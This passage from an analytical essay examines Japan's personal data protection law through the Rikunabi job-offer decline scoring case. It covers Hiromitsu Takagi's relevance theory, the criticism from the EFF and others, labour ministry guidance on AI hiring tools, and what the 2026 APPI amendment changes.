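Before the Rikunabi case, Takagi had already seen the problem with device identifiers, the codes (such as cookies) that distinguish one browser or phone from another. In *Towards a Regulation for Personal Data Protection*, the first article in his long series, Takagi (2017) wrote that the 2015 revision of the APPI had failed to protect records of individual behaviour tied to such identifiers, even though people understood that this was necessary. Rikunabi began selling scores based on this kind of record in 2018.

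In the third article, published in 2018, Takagi repeated the criticism and added that nobody had clarified what "easily matched" means in the definition of personal information. He wanted to settle the difference between information that a holder can match and information that it can match easily, and he addressed his proposals to the next revision of the Act, which turned out to be the 2020 amendment. He repeated the complaint about device identifiers in the fourth article, published the year the Diet passed the amendment.

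Takagi's later theory goes further and defines "identify" differently. In the January 2025 slides, he argues that data identify a person if someone can use them systematically to treat that person differently from others. Anyone who plans to make decisions about individuals must have some code for telling them apart, and Takagi considers that enough to make the data identifiable. Even if the holder plans no such decisions, the data are identifiable if the holder or someone else could use them to make such decisions.

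Under this definition, the line about applicant 1043 was personal data before it left Recruit Communications, even though the company did not have the student's name. The ID picked out one student, and the employer could use it to treat that student differently. Takagi does not apply the definition to Rikunabi in the slides, but the sender-based test seems incompatible with it.

### Did lawmakers draw on Takagi?

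Takagi had chances to influence the reform. He gave the Commission his opinions in May 2019, as it prepared to review the Act. On 21 February 2020, less than four months before the amendment passed, he spoke to a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. But he lists that talk among his proposals on the reuse of medical data, not on cookies or recruitment.

There is no comparable evidence that anyone used Takagi's ideas. The minister and the official whom Takechi quotes do not mention him, and Mori attributes the rule to the case. Takagi does not claim credit either. His defense of his record in the 2025 slides covers the Suica dispute, the 2015 revision and medical data, but not the 2020 rule.

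The amendment also differed substantially from what Takagi wanted. He had called for the Act to cover behavioural records tied to device identifiers, but the Diet left them outside the definition of personal information and regulated only some transfers of them. His articles also sought to unify one provision across the private and public sectors. In 2021 the Diet merged the separate statutes for the two sectors, which was closer to his proposal but went much further, and the similarity does not show that the idea came from him.

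His own articles give another reason to doubt his influence. If people involved in the 2015 revision already understood that this data needed protection, officials did not need Takagi to point out the gap in 2019, only a reason to act on it, which the Rikunabi case provided. He may still have had some effect, since officials can absorb an argument at a hearing without citing it. We can say with confidence only that he described the problem early and that the Diet later adopted a narrower remedy than his.

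### Two criticisms of the remedy

The EFF thought the amendment did too little. Its main complaint was that the APPI still does not treat a cookie as personal data, even when a company has attached a large record of someone's behaviour to it. Sugiyama and the EFF called this a mistake, because a profile built through cookies is just as sensitive without a name. The name is also often easy to find, since some companies sell services that link cookies to email addresses, phones or real names.

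They preferred the European approach, under which data can be personal if they single someone out. Suppose an advertising company predicts that the user of a certain browser is unlikely to accept a job at a bank, and stops showing that browser the bank's vacancies. The company never learns the user's name and doesn't share the prediction with anyone. Article 31 does not apply, even though the user has lost a chance to see the jobs. The EFF is right that this is a serious gap.

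Takagi's definition of identifiable data would also close it, since the company is using the cookie to treat one person differently. He does not assess the category of person-related information in the 2025 slides, but his theory gives him reasons both to welcome and to dislike it. Article 31 controls some data that could reach a decision-maker, which he thinks is the purpose of limits on transfer. But it does so by requiring consent, and Takagi considers Japan's general rule of consent for transfers excessive. He thinks lawmakers fell back on consent because nobody had worked out what improper processing was. He adds that consent requests worry consumers, who may suspect a trap or fear that pressing the button makes them responsible for whatever follows.

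The EFF and Takagi would therefore both extend the law to cookies, but the EFF emphasises the user's prior consent, while Takagi would ask whether the browsing records were relevant to the decision. A student's consent would not make them relevant.

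## Would the law now stop a similar service?

The law would probably not stop a similar service if the students had properly agreed to it. The APPI has no rule against predicting that a named student will decline a job offer, and the amendment that the Diet passed in July 2026 does not add one. The main obstacle is a set of notices the labour ministry sent out in 2019, which carry less force than a statute.

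### A service with everyone's consent

Suppose a job site is designed to avoid Rikunabi's mistakes. Before a student applies to a car maker, the site explains on a separate screen that it will analyse the pages the student views, predict how likely the student is to turn down a job offer from the car maker, and send the car maker that score. The site scores only students who agree, and those who refuse can still apply.

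The lawyer Koichi Shiraishi sets out the rules such a service would face in *労働者の採用選考に伴う個人情報の取扱い* (2026), a survey in the Japanese Journal of Labour Studies. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a company is in principle free to choose whom it hires and to look into applicants' beliefs when choosing. Later statutes have narrowed that freedom.

The APPI requires the employer to tell applicants about the analysis. Shiraishi quotes suitable wording, which says that the employer will analyse behavioural history as well as CVs and interviews, and use the result to decide whom to hire. The imaginary site's screen is at least as clear, and the students' consent covers the transfer of the score. Article 19, which bans improper use, would matter if the employer used the scores to discriminate illegally, but rejecting applicants because they are likely to decline an offer is not obviously illegal.

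The APPI also does little about sensitive inferences. According to Shiraishi, most lawyers think a company that generates information has not "acquired" it. On this view, the special consent rule for sensitive information does not apply when software infers that an applicant is ill. Yamamoto wanted to close this gap.

The Employment Security Act is stricter. An employer may collect only the information it needs for its purpose, and Shiraishi doubts that this usually covers an applicant's past bankruptcy, which has little to do with aptitude or ability. This is close to Takagi's relevance requirement. Under it, the ministry could ask why a car maker needs to know what a student reads at night. But an applicant can lift the limit by consenting, so it would not stop a service that has applicants' consent, which is the case at issue here.

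Employers may not normally collect information about applicants' family origins, beliefs or union membership, and Shiraishi thinks consent alone does not change this. The ministry's examples of beliefs include a person's newspapers and favourite books, so a model that drew on what students read could break this rule. But it is unclear whether inferring a belief counts as collecting it. In its principles of fair hiring, the ministry goes further and asks employers to judge people only on aptitude and ability, though Shiraishi points out that these principles have no basis in statute.

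In its 2019 notices, the ministry warned job sites that consent might not be enough and asked employers' associations to have their members avoid such services. Shiraishi concludes that an employer can probably analyse information it got directly from applicants, even to predict who will decline. An employer that hires an outside company that adds data from elsewhere may satisfy the APPI but still face objections under the Employment Security Act.

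The imaginary site could reply that the notices describe students who did not know what was happening or could not realistically refuse, whereas its own students knew and were able to refuse. The ministry could answer that few applicants feel free to refuse a company they want to work for. The ministry's argument is stronger, but it would be relying on a notice that only asks companies to hold back, and only until the employer has decided whom to hire.

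### What employers use now

Shiraishi does not describe any current product that predicts declined offers, but does describe two other kinds of tool, drawing on a 2025 consultants' report for the labour ministry. One uses AI to interview applicants and rate their qualities. The other learns from a company's past hiring decisions and gives each new applicant a pass/fail score. Employers hope these tools will save work, judge applicants more consistently and find people they would otherwise have missed. Some employers also pay investigators to look for applicants' anonymous social media accounts. Shiraishi gives no figures for how common these practices are.

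Pass/fail scoring raises Takagi's question more directly than the decline scores did, because nobody can claim that the score is not for selection. It can also repeat past mistakes, as in Shiraishi's example of a recruiting system that Amazon abandoned. The system learned mostly from men's CVs and rated men more highly. In Japan, such a system could break both the equal opportunity law and Article 19. But those rules help because the system disadvantaged women. If it had favoured people who applied in the morning, it is not obvious that either rule would have helped.

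### What Takagi asked for

Takagi's proposals target this gap. In June 2024 he sent the Commission an opinion, mainly about where he thought the APPI was too strict, and in November he answered its questions about the Act's basic assumptions. The January 2025 slides, which he presented to a government panel on data use, summarise both.

He wants the APPI to require that data used to evaluate people or make decisions about them be relevant, and to let people make a company stop using data that isn't. He also wants the Commission to intervene directly, since individuals can't be expected to catch every problem. He finds a precedent in the 1977 report of the US Privacy Protection Study Commission, which recommended a government body to judge whether an item of information was irrelevant or unnecessary to a decision. The US commission also expected that a person would one day object to the collection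 of some items as "nobody's business but his own".

These proposals would allow two things that the present Act does not. A student who learned that the site counted late-night browsing could demand that it stop, even after consenting to the score. The Commission could ask the site to justify each input without waiting for a complaint.

In *Significance of “the Principle of Relevance” in the Personal Information Protection System* (2024), another Japanese scholar, Koichi Hasegawa, examines the idea for public bodies and finds a similar principle in existing administrative law scholarship and court decisions. That may make relevance easier to introduce for a government office than for a private employer, which is by default free to choose whom it hires.

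Takagi would also relax the law. He argues that companies should be able to share data without consent when it is used only for statistics and the law bars anyone from using it for decisions about individuals. In March 2025 he posted an AI model's summary of his June opinion on the same page as *日本版 AI Act 法案を生成AIが盛大にディスる* (2025). The summary lists his conditions: a ban on using the data for decisions about individuals, a rule binding the recipient to the stated purpose, and controls to stop the data circulating further.

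### Last year's applicants and this year's

In his February 2026 essay on CNIL, the French data protection authority, Takagi discusses whether this exemption should cover training a predictive model. The answer matters in Europe because the GDPR presumes that reusing data for statistics is compatible with the purpose for which a company collected it, so calling training "statistics" makes the reuse easier to justify.

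Under CNIL's 2024 guidance, statistical processing must produce aggregate figures "for themselves", not for later decisions. CNIL does not count training a model as statistics because it is a means to something else. The essay's objection is that this rule would also exclude a census whose results help a government plan infrastructure. Even an average salary can help a bank judge a loan applicant.

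Takagi prefers the approach in the explanatory memorandum to a 1997 Council of Europe recommendation, which allows statistics to inform general decisions, such as a vaccination campaign, but forbids using the data a person contributed to make an individual decision about that person. He argues that a trained model's parameters are like a more complicated average, because they summarise patterns across many people, and therefore that the harm lies in applying a model rather than building it.

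Suppose an employer tells the job site which of last year's 200 applicants declined. The site compares their browsing and finds that visits to rivals' pages after an offer should raise the score. This rule describes the 200 people as a group, and the employer is no longer deciding whether to hire them. Under Takagi's approach, the site would not need their consent to derive the rule, as long as nobody used their records to make decisions about them.

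To score one of this year's applicants, however, the site must apply the rule to that student's own browsing record. The employer may then treat the student differently, so every item taken from the record must be relevant to the employer's purpose.

The same person's data can be used both to score that person and to train a model that scores others. Rikunabi scored members of the class of 2019, whose records could then have helped train models for the class of 2020. Takagi would judge the two uses separately.

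In 2023, the law professor Masahiro Sogabe raised the difficulty that people may later use a trained model to evaluate individuals, whereas they do not necessarily use statistics that way. Takagi replies that people use averages to evaluate individuals all the time. Whether they use a model or an average, they also need data about the individual, and the law can require that data to be relevant and accurate.

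Takagi is right that there is no sharp line between an average and a simple model, but he goes too far in claiming that restricting a model's creation can never prevent its misuse. Recruit Career built each model to score one employer's applicants. If enough of the previous year's students had been able to refuse the use of their data, and had done so, the company might have had no usable model. This would be an odd form of protection, though, because this year's students would depend on the choices of people who had already found jobs and had little reason to care.

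### The dispute over consent

Takagi answers several critics in the 2025 slides. He chose the quotations, so they may not show the critics' arguments at their best.

Ryoji Mori argues that a person's involvement is an important part of the proper data handling that the APPI requires, not just a means to it. Takagi replies that this conflates two claims. He accepts that people have rights to see and correct their data and to stop its use, but not that they have a right to prevent any processing they haven't consented to. Because individuals can't supervise companies alone, he wants the Commission to check data quality as well.

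Mori also thinks an extra step before data becomes statistics, such as a transfer to another company, needs separate assessment and the person's involvement. Takagi says Mori gives no reason for this, but a fairly obvious one is that last year's browsing records may still identify people when they reach the recipient, and the recipient could leak them or use them for something else. Takagi accepts that risk and would control it by law. An advantage of Mori's position is that a person could refuse before the transfer.

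MyDataJapan, a group that promotes individual control over data, wants people to be able to understand the risks in advance and decide for themselves. Takagi calls this the logic of the strong, because even with full disclosure only experts could judge the risks. His argument is convincing in the case of job seekers, since a student interested in 27 companies, about the average in Recruit Career's survey, might have to assess 27 different models. Takagi still wants fuller disclosure, because people can't object to irrelevant data if they don't know a company is using it.

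The Commission's staff asked a consumer group what harm worried it most. The group cited businesses that people need to use and whose terms they therefore have to accept. Takagi takes this as evidence that consumer groups cannot name a harm other than leaks. That seems unfair, at least in the Rikunabi case, where the labour ministry reportedly raised the same concern about students who depended on the site.

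Takagi has the stronger argument when the data are irrelevant. Consent does not make late-night browsing relevant, and a student who agrees to the score may still lose a job because of it. His critics have a better case when the data are relevant, because his test might let a car maker use weeks of reading about banks as evidence that a student will decline its offer. The student may have good reasons for keeping that reading private, and only a right to refuse would let them do so.

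Timing also supports the critics' case. Rikunabi's service had been running for 16 months when the Commission questioned Recruit Career. A regulator may check relevance only after employers have made their decisions, whereas a student can refuse consent beforehand. The two protections are compatible, and a student would be better off with both.

### What the 2026 amendment changes

The Commission published its final policy for the review on 9 January 2026. Yuko Kawai and Noriya Ishikawa of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi report in *個人情報保護法 いわゆる3年ごと見直しの制度改正方針の公表* (2026) that the policy combined easier use of data, including for AI development, with fines and rules better matched to risk. The cabinet sent a bill to the Diet on 7 April, and the Diet passed it on 10 July. The government promulgated it a week later.

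Most of the new rules are not yet in force. Masayuki Watanabe of the Miyake law office explains in *個人情報保護法ニュースNo22* (2026) that some penalty provisions start on 17 January 2027. The main part must start by 16 July 2028, on a date the cabinet will set.

The best-known change is close to Takagi's proposal on statistics. A company will be able to give personal data to another without consent if the recipient uses it only for statistics or similar analysis. Both companies must publish what they are doing and make a written agreement. The recipient may not use the data for anything else and generally may not pass it on. The government told the Diet that AI development can qualify but that scoring individuals cannot. Watanabe therefore says the exception does not, in principle, cover AI that scores job candidates.

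The Act therefore treats last year's applicants differently from this year's, much as Takagi does, though it may not draw the line in exactly the same place. The exception covers only analysis that poses little risk to people's rights, under rules the Commission will write. Watanabe gives selection and solicitation as examples of purposes that would not qualify. If the Commission agrees, the exception might not cover even the training of a model to find likely decliners, a step in which Takagi sees no harm.

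Other changes would have affected the original Rikunabi service. Contractors will have a direct duty not to use a client's data beyond the work they were hired to do, and Watanabe thinks that mixing several clients' data would breach it. This is relevant to the experts' complaint that Recruit Career should have kept each client's data separate. The ban on improper use will also extend to data that does not name a person but can be used to reach them, including data tied to online identifiers. This would bring many cookie records under the ban, though what counts as improper use will stay as narrow as before.

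The amendment also introduces fines based on what a company earned from a violation. A company can be fined for transferring more than 1,000 people's data without consent if it did not take proper care and the harm was more than minor. Recruit Career passed on 7,983 students' data without consent, so its transfer might well have qualified. If the Commission had counted only the income from those students, roughly 1,700 yen each, the fine would have been about 14 million yen, which is small for a company of Recruit's size. The Commission also faulted the company's security in August 2019, but security failures cannot lead to a fine.

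None of this would stop the imaginary site, because it has consent for every transfer. None of the changes described in Watanabe's guide, which covers the whole amendment, requires data to be relevant to a decision. People will get a broader right to stop companies using face-recognition data or data about children under 16, even if the company has broken no rule, but a 21-year-old looking for a first job gets no such right over a score. Stricter rules on profiling are listed for the next review, three years after the new law takes effect, which could be in 2031.

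According to Watanabe's account of the Diet debates, the main dispute was whether companies should be able to obtain and share sensitive data, such as medical histories with names attached, for statistics without consent. This is a serious concern about secrecy, but it has little to do with how an employer uses a score. An opposition amendment to exclude sensitive data failed.

Two months before the bill reached the Diet, Takagi predicted in a Japanese note accompanying the CNIL essay that people would dispute the statistics exception, objecting to the treatment of AI training as statistics. He also worried that CNIL's view could affect the EU's recognition of Japan's data protection as adequate. These remarks show that he supported the planned exception, but he was not judging the law that passed.

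The March 2025 posts include an AI model's tally of how Takagi's proposals were faring, which listed the exemption for statistics as "adopted" and the relevance requirement as "unconfirmed". The first label does not prove that officials took the idea from him, but the final law does include the exemption. The Diet also created an exception for transfers that clearly match what a person expects, such as a booking site sending a guest's details to a hotel. According to the AI summary of his June opinion, Takagi wanted the data quality principle in place before companies could make transfers within their stated purpose without consent, but the Diet relaxed the consent rule without adding a relevance requirement.
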